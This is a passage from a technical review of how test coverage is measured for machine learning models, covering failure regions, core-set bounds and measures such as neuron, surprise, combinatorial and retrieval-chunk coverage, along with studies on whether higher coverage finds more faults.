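These inputs form a diagonal strip with 3.5 per cent of the square's area. The strip is about 0.71 wide, so the largest ball inside it has a radius of about 0.35. A square grid needs 400 tests to bring every point within that distance of a test. With random sampling, 85 tests have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the strip, and 400 tests would miss it less than once in a million attempts. Guaranteeing a hit on a long, thin failure region therefore takes far more tests than making a hit very likely.

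In ordinary software, failures seem to cluster enough for spreading tests out to help. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* cites a claim that failing inputs form blocks and strips more often than scattered points. Chen and colleagues tested 12 small numerical programs with planted errors. For each new test, they drew ten random candidates and ran the one farthest from earlier tests. They reached the first failure with 1 to 52 per cent fewer tests than random testing.

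Testers may have little more to gain. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) derives a limit on how much assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of failure patterns can improve testing, and finds that some existing methods are already close to it. *Adaptive random testing an illusion of effectiveness* (2011) argues that spreading tests out, as adaptive random testing does, is of little use in most situations.

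Text changes in discrete steps, which complicates the argument. If the radius is smaller than the distance between any text and its nearest neighbour, each ball contains only one text. Every failure region then contains a ball, as the argument requires, but covering all the inputs means testing every text.

A tester can avoid guessing the size of failure regions by limiting how fast the model's outputs change. Suppose a network's confidence in each class is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant, λ, times the distance between inputs. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2λr on a test, the network gives the same label to every input within r of that test. With λ = 2 and r = 0.1, a lead of more than 0.4 is enough. If the correct label is also the same for every input within r of the test, there are no failures among them.

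Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the area around a single image. Checking a finite grid of altered images is enough to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, with an error limited by the grid spacing. They note that any network with bounded inputs has some finite λ, but that a tight value is hard to estimate. There are also too many combinations of changes to search in full, so their software calculates upper and lower bounds on the distance.

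### Inputs outside the demand set

The objectives in the previous section measure coverage of the demand set, which is only a sample of the possible inputs. If the model on the line fails at 15, that failure does not affect any objective, because 15 is not in the demand set. Tests at 2, 11 and 20 cover the whole demand set at radius 2, but the test nearest to 15 is 4 away. The inputs the model receives in use may also differ systematically from the sample.

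Coverage of a random sample carries over to new inputs from the same source only as a proportion. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) show in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* that, for a large enough sample, the share of the sample within distance r of at least one of k chosen points is close to the probability that a new input is, whichever k points the tester picks. The sample size needed grows with k and, in their general result for Euclidean distance, with the number of dimensions.

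More simply, a tester can draw a second random sample after choosing the tests and use it to bound the uncovered share of inputs, in the same way as a failure rate. If the sample has 3,000 inputs and all of them lie within r of a test, the uncovered share is below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, but a failure region could still fit inside the uncovered part.

### The cost of a complete cover

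Suppose each input is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. With r = 0.1, each test covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so five tests cover one edge of the space and 5^m tests cover all of it. No arrangement can use fewer, since each test covers at most 1/5^m of the volume. Mathematicians call this minimum the covering number.

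| Dimensions | Tests needed at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |
| 38 | about 3.6 × 10^26 |

For an embedding with 768 coordinates, a common length, the number has 537 digits. Research on spreading tests in ordinary software has mostly avoided this problem by using inputs with few dimensions. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* reports that 96 per cent of 73 simulation studies used two-dimensional inputs, and none used more than 15 dimensions.

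The usual reply is that real data fill very little of the space. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and those that look like photographs may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. That surface's number of dimensions is called the data's intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) puts it mostly between 5 and 38 for language-model representations with 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

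If a cube of the same dimension is a fair stand-in, a cover therefore needs between 3,125 tests and the 27-digit number in the table. Even small neighbourhoods can require many tests. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of many machine-written variations on a single medical text. For the variations written by one of the models, the estimates ranged from 4 to 32, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed.

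The estimates also depend on the representation. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that they are sensitive to the choice of embedding. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that they change with the instruction given to the embedding model. It also cites work in which a training setting lowered the intrinsic dimension but made the embeddings worse at finding relevant texts. A low dimension can thus mean that an embedding has discarded detail, possibly the detail that triggers a failure. A tester who chooses such an embedding needs fewer tests to cover the inputs but has less reason to think that the AI behaves similarly on neighbouring inputs.

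Intrinsic dimension does help with proportions. Do and colleagues prove a version of their result that does not depend on the number of coordinates. It requires the data and the chosen points to lie on a surface that is nearly flat at small scales, and the data must not be too concentrated in any part of that surface, but an attacker's inputs can lie off it.

### The core-set bound

The best-known theorem connecting the centre objective to a model's errors comes from research on training. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) asked which inputs in a large unlabelled pool people should label so that a model trained on them does well on the whole pool. They call the chosen inputs a core-set. They measure error by the loss, which is 0 for a perfect output and rises as the output gets worse.

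The theorem assumes that the pool is a random sample, that the labelled inputs cover it within r, and that the trained model has zero loss on all of them. The loss can never exceed L, and it changes by at most λ per unit of distance if the label stays the same. For each of the C classes, the probability that it is the correct one changes by at most μ per unit. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, for a pool of n inputs,

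|average loss on the pool − average loss on the labelled inputs| ≤ r(λ + μLC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n).

Only r depends on which inputs people label, so Sener and Savarese choose inputs to make r as small as possible, which is the centre objective. If the labelled inputs serve as tests and a model has zero loss on all of them, the right-hand side is an upper bound on its average loss on the demand set.

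A limit on the average loss can hold even if the model fails on every input in a small region, such as the earlier 50 black cats among 5,000 photographs. With a maximum loss of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term of the bound alone is about 0.017, while getting every black cat wrong adds only 0.01 to the average loss.

The assumptions are stronger than the conclusion. The proof bounds the expected loss on each input in the pool in terms of its distance from the nearest labelled input. If a small failure region lies next to a passing test, either the loss or the correct label must change abruptly, which is impossible if λ and μ are small. A tester who knew that λ and μ were small could rule out such regions among the covered inputs, but would be relying on that knowledge rather than on the average.

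Sener and Savarese prove that λ is finite for a convolutional network, a common type of image model. Their value for λ is √(C − 1)/C times α to the power of the number of layers, where α is the largest total weight of the connections into any one unit. With 10 classes, 16 layers and α = 2, λ is about 19,700. The loss they use cannot exceed about 1.41, so the bound is useful only if r is below 0.00007. They note that scaling down the weights can make α arbitrarily small without changing any label. However, the scaled-down network would be less confident, so its loss on the labelled inputs would no longer be near zero.

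The experiments measured distance between the activations of the network's final layer instead of between images. Most of the network then no longer contributes to λ, but this distance is least reliable where the model has learned the wrong feature. For example, a classifier that relies on fur colour may produce almost the same activations for a black cat and a black dog. The correct label then changes completely over a tiny distance, which makes μ enormous.

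*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows that zero loss on the labelled inputs is not enough when labels are partly random. Suppose every label is a coin toss, and a model trained on one labelled input always predicts that input's label. The model has zero loss on that input, and both λ and μ are zero because nothing varies with distance. Apart from the small sampling term, the bound therefore implies zero loss on the pool, yet the model is wrong about half the time. The proof requires the model to have zero loss at each labelled input for every label that could have occurred there.

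Equilbey also derives a bound that uses the mean distance to the nearest labelled input, which the median objective minimises. With tests at 2 and 11, the inputs on the line are on average 2 away from the nearest test. If the loss can rise by at most 1/9 per unit of distance from a passing test, the average loss is at most 2/9. The model could still fail completely at 20, which is 9 away from the nearest test, and have an average loss of 1/8.

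To find out when the original bound is informative, Equilbey compares the radius r with Δ, the smallest distance between two inputs in the pool that have different labels. If the labels are certain, the probability of a class goes from 0 to 1 over that distance, so μ is at least 1/Δ. The bound can then fall below the maximum loss only if r is less than Δ/C. In a pool of 1,297 images of handwritten digits, Δ/C is 0.12, but the two closest images are 0.33 apart, so r can fall below 0.12 only if the entire pool is labelled.

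Equilbey's version avoids the factor C, but the radius still has to be below Δ. The greedy method for the centre objective had to label 53.9 per cent of the digits to reach a radius that small, and 89.5 per cent of a second pool of 2,000 digit images compared by their pixels. At that radius, copying the label of the nearest labelled image gives the right answer for every remaining image, so the trained model is no longer needed for the rest of the pool.

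## How input coverage is measured for AI models

Testers rarely know how small a failure region could be or how quickly a model's outputs change, so they can seldom use the guarantees in the previous section. More often they report a coverage score, which measures how thoroughly a test set samples the possible inputs. They can usually calculate it before anyone has judged an output. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage scores and describes three uses for them: deciding whether a test set is adequate, guiding the generation of new inputs and choosing which inputs to label.

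Most of the scores are percentages, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

| Measure | Denominator | Meaning of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Radius coverage | Inputs in the demand set | Every demand input lies within the radius of a test |
| t-way combinatorial coverage | Possible combinations of values of t features | Each combination occurs in some test |
| Input distribution coverage | Plausible combinations of intervals in a learned space | Each combination contains some test |
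| Surprise coverage | Bands of novelty up to a chosen limit | Each band contains some test |
| Neuron coverage | Units inside the model | Some test activates each unit |
| Chunk coverage | Passages in a document collection | The system retrieves each passage for some test |
| Category coverage | Values on a list that someone drew up | Each value applies to some test |

### Distances to the nearest test

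Radius coverage is the maximal coverage objective written as a percentage:

coverage at radius r = (number of inputs x in D with d(x, T) ≤ r) / (number of inputs in D).

On the line, tests at 2 and 11 give 87.5 per cent coverage at radius 2. The mean distance to the nearest test is 2, and the worst is 9. Neither distance has a natural equivalent of 100 per cent coverage. The best possible value of each is 0, which requires every demand input to have the same representation as some test.

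A tester who does not want to defend a single radius can report coverage at every radius. Tests at 2 and 11 cover 25 per cent of the inputs at radius 0, 62.5 per cent at radius 1, 87.5 per cent at radius 2 and 100 per cent at radius 9. On a graph of coverage against radius, the worst distance is the radius at which the curve reaches 100 per cent. The mean distance is the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line, which is 0.75 + 0.375 + 7 × 0.125 = 2.

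Coverage depends on the demand set as much as on the tests. If developers draw the demand set from a log in which 90 per cent of requests are for a shop's opening hours, a single test can reach 90 per cent coverage. Removing near-duplicates from the log would lower that score without any change to the tests. Mean distance also depends on the embedding model, so 0.2 under one model is not comparable with 0.2 under another.

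### Combinations of features

Combinatorial coverage uses a list of features instead of a distance. Each feature takes one of a fixed set of values, so a tester has to divide a continuous feature such as brightness into bands. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the definition

t-way coverage = (number of t-way combinations that occur in T) / (number of valid t-way combinations),

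where a t-way combination fixes the values of t features and leaves the others free.

Suppose someone testing the cat-and-dog classifier records three yes-or-no features of each photograph: whether the animal is black, whether the light is dim and whether the animal faces away from the camera. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a black animal in dim light that faces the camera is 110. Each of the three pairs of features can take four pairs of values, for a total of 12, and four tests can cover all 12.

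| Test | Black, dim | Black, facing away | Dim, facing away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The four tests have 100 per cent two-way coverage. But if the classifier fails only on 111, a black animal facing away in dim light, it passes all of them. Each pair of values in 111 occurs in one of the tests, with the remaining feature at 0. Measuring three-way coverage would reveal the gap, since the tests include only four of the eight full combinations, or 50 per cent.

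Testers use small values of t because full combinations quickly become too numerous to test. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives the example of ten features with five values each, which have 9,765,625 full combinations. Two-way coverage needs far fewer tests, because these features have only 1,125 pairs of values and each test covers 45 of them. Cody and colleagues cite evidence from ordinary software that a limited number of interactions between components cause nearly all failures. That finding may not apply to neural networks, which have no comparable list of components.

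The denominator of a coverage measure should include only feature combinations that can occur. Cody and colleagues describe images of handwritten digits by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, the average pixel value, and the image's region on a map of numbers produced by an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Ten digits and two loop values make 20 pairs, but half of these are impossible, such as a 1 with a loop. If the impossible pairs stayed in the denominator, no test set could cover more than half of the 20.

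Cody and colleagues also compare two datasets by calculating the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. They rotated 10,000 images by 90 degrees and found that 9 per cent of the value pairs in the rotated images did not occur in the upright ones, but 3,152 of the rotated images contained at least one missing pair. The upright images therefore cover 91 per cent of the pairs in the rotated set, but only 68 per cent of the rotated images have all their pairs covered.

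Rotating a digit barely changes its first three features. In early experiments without the autoencoder region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and the model's errors on rotated digits. A tester who listed only those three obvious features could have reported high coverage for digits at angles the model had never seen.

### A learned map of the inputs

Features of photographs are hard to list by hand, so Dola and colleagues learn them with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network they train on the same images as the model under test. The VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and its training pushes the values in each position, or dimension, towards a standard bell curve. This makes it easy to divide the space of possible lists into parts of known probability. Input distribution coverage then takes five steps.

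1. A filter discards tests that look unlike the training data.
2. The VAE turns each remaining test into a list of coordinates.
3. The tester drops dimensions that hardly vary between images.
4. The tester divides each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability and discards tests in very improbable parts of the space.
5. The tester counts the t-way combinations of intervals that contain a test and divides by the number possible in the rest of the space.

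Dola and colleagues work through an example with four test images for a dataset of simple white shapes on black. One image is entirely black, and the filter removes it. The VAE has ten dimensions, of which five hardly vary. The other five are divided into four intervals each, making 20 intervals to cover. The three remaining tests cover 11 of them, which gives a one-way score of 55 per cent, and two more tests are enough to reach 100 per cent.

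Those five images cover at most 50 of the 160 pairs of intervals (31 per cent) and 50 of the 640 triples (8 per cent). *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), an earlier proposal, requires a test in every full combination of intervals, so the denominator is k^m for m dimensions with k intervals each. Dola and colleagues calculate that this would be around 10^81 for several of their datasets.

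Dola and colleagues chose triples and 20 intervals per dimension for their experiments. Pairs had reached high coverage too early, and with 20 intervals none of the standard test sets scored above 80 per cent. The scores therefore depend partly on how demanding the researchers chose to make the measure. They suggest that developers similarly choose how many improbable inputs to include in the denominator, with more for critical systems.

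The choice of VAE also changes the denominator. Dola and colleagues trained four VAEs on images of clothing, and the number of useful dimensions ranged from 4 to 15. With 20 intervals per dimension, this gives between 32,000 and 3.64 million triples, before removing improbable ones. They report that the measure detects variation in the tests about equally well with different VAEs, but that does not make the percentages comparable. With one clothing VAE, 100 per cent coverage is unattainable because one dimension varies just enough to keep, but no image falls in its outer intervals.

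The filter prevents unrealistic images from inflating the score, but it may also discard realistic ones of a kind missing from the training data. If the training photographs contain no black cats, a VAE trained on them is unlikely to have a region of its latent space for black cats. A test set without black cats could then score 100 per cent, and the filter might remove an image of one if someone added it.

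### Novelty relative to the training data

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) measure how unfamiliar each test is to the model. They first record the model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce, for every training input.

For a new photograph that the model labels "dog", let a be the distance from its activations to those of the nearest training photograph with the same predicted label. Let b be the distance from that training photograph's activations to those of the nearest training photograph that the model labels "cat". The surprise of the new photograph is a/b, so distances of 3 and 2 give a surprise of 1.5. In another version, surprise is the negative logarithm of the density of training activations around those of the new photograph.

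The tester turns surprise into coverage by dividing the range from 0 to an upper limit into equal bands and calculating the percentage of bands that contain a test. With a limit of 2 and four bands, tests with surprise 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 fall in the first and third bands, so coverage is 50 per cent. The tester has to choose the limit because surprise has no maximum. Kim and colleagues point out that a picture of a traffic sign may have extremely high surprise for an animal classifier but is irrelevant to testing it.

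Each test falls in only one band, so covering 1,000 bands takes at least 1,000 tests. Kim and colleagues note that this is therefore not the usual set covering problem, in which one test can cover several targets. A tester who knows the surprise of every candidate test can pick one from each occupied band.

Two photographs can be equally surprising for unrelated reasons, yet either one covers their band. The measure also uses the model's predicted labels rather than the correct ones. If the model processes a black cat much as it processes black dogs, the cat's activations will lie close to theirs and its surprise will be low. An ordinary photograph of a dog could then cover the same band, so the tester would have no reason to add the cat.

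In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) divide the observed range of surprise into bands instead of setting an upper limit in advance. They keep the range, the number of bands and the chosen network layer fixed when comparing test sets. They also warn that neither surprise coverage nor input distribution coverage is a direct substitute for the share of faults a test set detects.

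### Units inside the model

Neuron coverage also requires access to the inside of the model, but it does not use the training data. It is the share of neurons, the small computing units in a network, that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold, such as 0. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced the measure, illustrates it with a toy network of eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, for a score of 62.5 per cent.

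The paper also describes an error that ordinary tests would probably miss. A picture of a clown with a red nose strongly activates the neurons for "nose" and "red" together, and the network labels the face a car. A picture of a red car and one of an ordinary face could activate the same two neurons separately, so a test set can reach 100 per cent neuron coverage without including a clown. Similarly, the four photographs covered all 12 pairs without including 111.

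Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that a few inputs are usually enough for high neuron coverage. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposes a stricter version. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. A single test can reach at most one section per neuron, so with 1,000 sections it scores no more than 0.1 per cent. Another measure in the paper counts outputs outside the training range. Full coverage would require tests that push every neuron both above and below its training range, which inputs resembling the training data rarely do.

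Researchers have developed many variants since, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines their use on language models. In all of them, the denominator comes from the model, and the demand set is not used. Retraining the model can therefore change the score even if the tests and the users' requests stay the same. Many testers also cannot calculate the score, because companies that sell access to a model often keep its internals private.

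### Spread among the tests

Aghababaeyan and colleagues study measures that need neither the model nor its outputs. One of them, geometric diversity, starts from a matrix V with a row for each test and a column for each feature, such as the coordinates of an embedding. The score is the determinant

G(T) = det(V Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. For two tests it equals the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two rows, and for larger sets it is a squared volume.

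Two tests with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular feature vectors and score 1. If the second test has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, the vectors are more alike and the score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two tests with identical features score 0, and so does any larger set that contains both. The score is also 0 whenever there are more tests than features, which limits the size of the test set.

Geometric diversity has no denominator, so no score means 100 per cent. Scores for test sets of different sizes are also hard to compare. If every row has length 1, adding a test can never raise the determinant, even when the new test is quite unlike the others.

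The formula contains only the tests, so it cannot measure how well they cover a demand set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately left out measures that compare one set of inputs with another. On the line, 0 and 20 are the two inputs farthest apart, but tests there cover only four of the eight inputs at radius 2 and leave a mean distance of 3.6. Tests at 2 and 11 are less than half as far apart, but they cover more inputs and leave a smaller mean distance.

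Diversity and coverage can also change independently. If users start sending thousands of inputs near 15, the coverage from tests at 2 and 11 falls sharply, but the gap between them is still 9. If the tester adds a second test at 11, coverage stays the same while the smallest gap falls to 0. An image of random pixels may well increase diversity without being close to anything users send. Diversity is more useful when a tester has no credible demand set but wants to avoid using the test budget on near-identical inputs.

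### Passages that a retrieval system finds

Some language-model systems answer questions from a collection of documents. The system splits the documents into short passages, called chunks, and computes an embedding for each. When a question arrives, the system finds the k chunks with the most similar embeddings and gives them to the language model with the question. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, score a set of test questions by

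chunk coverage = (number of chunks retrieved for at least one question) / (number of chunks in the collection).

In their example, someone asks how much a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The system retrieves three chunks, which give the 2023 revenue ($8 million), the 2024 revenue ($10 million) and the location of the head office. It correctly answers that revenue grew by 25 per cent. If the collection has 100 chunks and every test question retrieves the same three, chunk coverage is 3 per cent, however good the answers are.

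In facility-location terms, the chunks are customers and each question is a facility that serves the k chunks it retrieves. Choosing questions to retrieve as many different chunks as possible is a maximal coverage problem, and Kim and colleagues use the greedy algorithm for it. On a collection of 13,444 chunks from financial reports, greedy selection needed 871 questions to reach half of the attainable coverage, while random selection needed 1,226. But all 3,454 available questions together retrieve only 13.3 per cent of the chunks, so half of the attainable coverage is less than 7 per cent of the collection.

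The highest attainable coverage in Kim and colleagues' five collections was 38.3 per cent. One collection had 2,160 chunks of patient records. A language model wrote questions aimed at chunks that earlier questions had not retrieved. Each of the 1,709 questions retrieved three chunks, but the 5,127 retrievals reached only about 549 different chunks. Kim and colleagues suggest that some parts of a collection may be hard to reach because language models struggle to write suitable questions.

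Kim and colleagues also compared chunk coverage with measures of diversity. Across random sets of 50 questions, the average correlation between coverage and the overlap in retrieved chunks was −0.86. Much of this correlation follows from how the two are calculated, because 50 questions make 150 retrievals and every repeated chunk leaves one fewer new chunk to count.

Full coverage is not always worth pursuing, since some chunks contain boilerplate or material outside the system's purpose. A score of 100 per cent means only that the system retrieved each chunk for at least one question, possibly one to which the chunk was irrelevant. The score also cannot show whether the collection lacks a document that users will ask about. Raising k from 3 to 10 can increase coverage for the same questions but cannot reduce it, so Kim and colleagues advise against using the score to compare different system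 designs.

### Categories that people draw up

Another approach for language-model systems is to list the kinds of situation that the tests should include. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, made such a list for systems that moderate comments on a student forum and a restaurant review site. It has 24 values in four dimensions: how severe a comment is, whom it targets, what it is about and what makes its style problematic. A language model assigned comments to these values with 89 per cent accuracy against human labels, so the coverage scores contain some error.

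Sixteen people wrote moderation instructions and built test sets, once with a tool that suggested test cases and once without it. Their test sets covered an average of 13.8 of the 24 values (58 per cent) with the tool and 11.7 (49 per cent) without it. The sets made with the tool were also larger, averaging 14.2 tests against 7.9, and Lee and Kahng acknowledge that this explains part of the difference in coverage. The smaller sets covered more values per test, as expected with diminishing returns.

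A score of 100 per cent would mean that each value applied to at least one comment. If the 24 values were divided evenly among the dimensions, there would be 216 pairs of values from different dimensions and 1,296 full combinations. A test set could include sarcasm, strong hostility and attacks on individuals without containing a comment that combines all three. Each value also counts equally, regardless of how often it occurs in use or how much harm a mistake would do.

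Lee and Kahng chose the categories, while the participants decided which comments were acceptable. In a company, the developers or a safety team would probably write the list of categories, and they can include only what they have thought of. Lee and Kahng also interviewed five people who build language-model applications. These developers described early releases as like extended trials, in which colleagues and users kept running into cases that nobody had anticipated.

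A comment that quotes someone else's insult to complain about it might be such a case. The comment would still receive a value in each of the four dimensions, so a test set could reach 100 per cent coverage without including one like it. If the developers noticed the omission and added a 25th value for quoted insults, the same test set's coverage would drop to 96 per cent.

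## Whether higher coverage goes with more failures found

Coverage scores help testers find failures only if high-scoring test sets tend to reveal more of them. Researchers check this by drawing many test sets, scoring each one and counting the failures it reveals.

The result depends on how a study counts failures. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier makes 20 mistakes on one set of 100 photographs, all on black cats. On another set it makes six, two each on black cats, dogs in snow and animals behind fences. The first set reveals more mistakes, but a developer would probably learn more from the second because it reveals three kinds of mistake.

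Aghababaeyan and colleagues first used the share of wrong answers, and found no significant correlation with either diversity or coverage. They suspected that repeated mistakes were distorting the comparison, so they counted groups of mistakes that seem to share a cause instead. The reasoning is sensible, but a positive result is weaker evidence when researchers have changed the outcome measure after a negative result.

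### Grouping mistakes into faults

Their study is early work on small image classifiers and uses six pairings of five network designs with four datasets. For each pairing, they grouped the mistakes in four steps.

1. They ran the trained network on the training and test images and collected every image it got wrong.
2. They described each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, the correct label and the label the network gave.
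3. They compressed these descriptions to fewer numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
4. They grouped the results with HDBSCAN, a method that treats dense areas as clusters and leaves isolated points out.

Each cluster counts as one fault, and a fault counts as found if the test set contains at least one image from its cluster. One network's 3,575 mistakes on small photographs of objects formed 177 clusters, while another's 9,270 mistakes on handwritten digits formed only 85. The number of clusters depends on the settings of the two methods. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each pairing and chose the one with the most clearly separated clusters.

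To check that a cluster had a single cause, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85 per cent of the images in that cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15 per cent, all of which the original network had got wrong. They did this for the ten largest clusters of two networks. The retrained versions got an average of 67 and 69 per cent of the held-out images right, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other clusters.

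This would happen if each cluster had its own cause, but it could also happen if the clusters only grouped similar-looking images. If a classifier gets white dogs and black cats wrong because it relies on fur colour, the clustering would probably separate them, since the animals look different and the labels are reversed. Retraining on one group might do little for the other, so the check would indicate two faults when there is only one failure mode. A cluster is therefore closer to a failure region in VGG-16's feature space than to a failure mode. The count may still be useful to a developer who wants to know how many separate repairs to make.

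The method also leaves out rare failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues dropped the 3 to 9 per cent of mistakes on the test images that belonged to no cluster, so an isolated mistake does not count as a failure found, however serious it is.

### Diversity and coverage in test sets of equal size

For each pairing, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. At each size, they calculated the rank correlation between a set's score and the number of faults it found. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Six pairings and five sizes gave 30 correlations for each measure.

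| Measure | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
| Sections of each neuron's training range reached | 5 |
| Neurons among the most active in their layer | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron outputs outside the training range | 2 |
| Neuron outputs above the training range | 2 |
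| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Geometric diversity did best by a wide margin, but the correlations were modest, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.39 in four of the pairings. At a coefficient of 0.3, the more diverse of two equally large test sets finds more faults roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast with coverage. With 60 sets, a coefficient has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so coefficients of 0.24 and 0.26 are counted as opposite results. The seven coverage measures produced 18 significant positive correlations out of 210, where chance alone would give about five. Coverage may therefore be slightly related to faults, but the relationship is too weak and inconsistent to guide a tester.

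The diversity result is worth replicating for two reasons. First, with 60 sets, chance should make the coefficients vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the 20 coefficients for those four pairings have a standard deviation of only 0.04. Second, grouping the mistakes made a surprisingly large difference in small sets. A network with 83 per cent accuracy makes about 17 mistakes on 100 images. If its 187 clusters were similar in size, those mistakes would fall in about 16 different clusters, so counting clusters would give almost the same answer as counting mistakes. Very uneven cluster sizes or chance could explain the difference.

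Both geometric diversity and the fault clusters use features from VGG-16, so varied images might reach more fault clusters simply because both measures reflect spread in the same space. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those the network got right, and counted how many of these clusters each test set reached. In eight comparisons on two pairings, this count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults (coefficients from −0.27 to 0.17).

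They take this as evidence that the shared features do not explain their main result. This small comparison is also discouraging for input coverage, because reaching more kinds of input was not associated with finding more kinds of mistake. The number of clusters of a demand set that the tests reach is a coverage score, and it is much more like maximal coverage than neuron coverage is.

All the test sets were random, so the study does not establish that deliberately choosing a diverse set would find more faults. The networks were also unusually weak, with accuracies of 83 to 88 per cent. The two that classified digits scored 84.5 and 87.9 per cent, whereas Cody and colleagues trained a digit classifier that reached 99 per cent on upright digits. If a model rarely fails, its failures may be much harder to reach by spreading tests out.

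### Predicting the share of faults found

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report much closer relationships using some of the same measures. Their method, TEASMA, predicts the share of a network's faults that a test set would find. They also count clusters of mistakes as faults.

The mutation score, an idea from ordinary software testing, gave the most accurate predictions. Programmers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change, and check how many the tests expose. A mutant of a neural network might have slightly different weights, the numbers the network learned in training. A test kills a mutant if the original network gets the test right and the mutant gets it wrong. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test kills.

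Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network classifies correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two images and another misclassifies all four. The tests kill both mutants, so the mutation score is 100 per cent. A stricter version of the score counts the digit classes in which the tests expose each mutant. The first mutant fails on two classes (3 and 5) and the second on three (3, 5 and 7). With ten classes for each mutant, the stricter score is five out of 20, or 25 per cent.

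Making mutants by altering a trained network is much faster than training each one from scratch. In a trial on handwritten digits, the analysis took less than 49 minutes with altered networks, while a method that trains each mutant from scratch took more than 123 hours. Critics object that changes made after training do not resemble real faults, so a tester needs evidence that test sets that kill more of these mutants also find more faults.

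TEASMA provides this evidence separately for each network. The tester uses only the training set to cluster the network's mistakes and draw many subsets of different sizes. The tester records each subset's score and the share of clusters it reaches, then fits a curve that predicts the share from the score. For a new test set, the tester calculates the score and uses the curve to predict the share, with a margin of error. If the prediction is high enough, people label the test set.

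Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried predicting the share of faults a test set would find, using seven networks and six image datasets. R², which is 1 when the predicted and actual shares lie on a straight line, was at least 0.94 with the mutation score and at least 0.90 with input distribution coverage or the distance version of surprise coverage. The typical error was about 9 percentage points with the mutation score, 17 with surprise coverage and 18 with input distribution coverage. A set predicted from input distribution coverage to find 60 per cent of the faults could therefore easily find 42 or 78 per cent.

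The raw scores are even harder to interpret. Before calibration, they were strongly related to the share of faults found, but for most networks the relationship was far from linear, and its shape varied widely between networks. An uncalibrated score of 80 per cent could therefore mean that a test set finds most of one network's faults but far fewer of another's.

The distance version of surprise coverage did well in the TEASMA study but had no significant positive correlation with fault detection in any of Aghababaeyan and colleagues' 30 comparisons. Much of the difference probably comes from test set size. Their comparisons used sets of equal size, whereas TEASMA's calibration uses subsets ranging from those that find almost no faults to those that find nearly all.

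Suppose a network has 100 failure clusters and each contains one in a thousand inputs. A random set of 100 tests reaches about 10 per cent of the clusters, 1,000 tests reach 63 per cent and 3,000 tests reach 95 per cent. Any score that also rises with the number of tests will predict these shares well, even if it is useless for choosing between two sets of 1,000. A fair baseline would predict the share from the number of tests alone, which the tester already knows.

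TEASMA also assumes that the training and test sets have similar distributions, so the predicted share leaves out faults on kinds of input missing from the training data, such as black cats.

### Misspelled words and language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines coverage of the units inside language models. The models include BERT and T5, which Google released in 2018 and 2019, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. All are much weaker than current systems, but their internals are public, which these measures require.

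Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. In their example, where a model judges whether two questions are equivalent, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reverses it. If coverage reflected failures, adding the texts that caused errors should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones.

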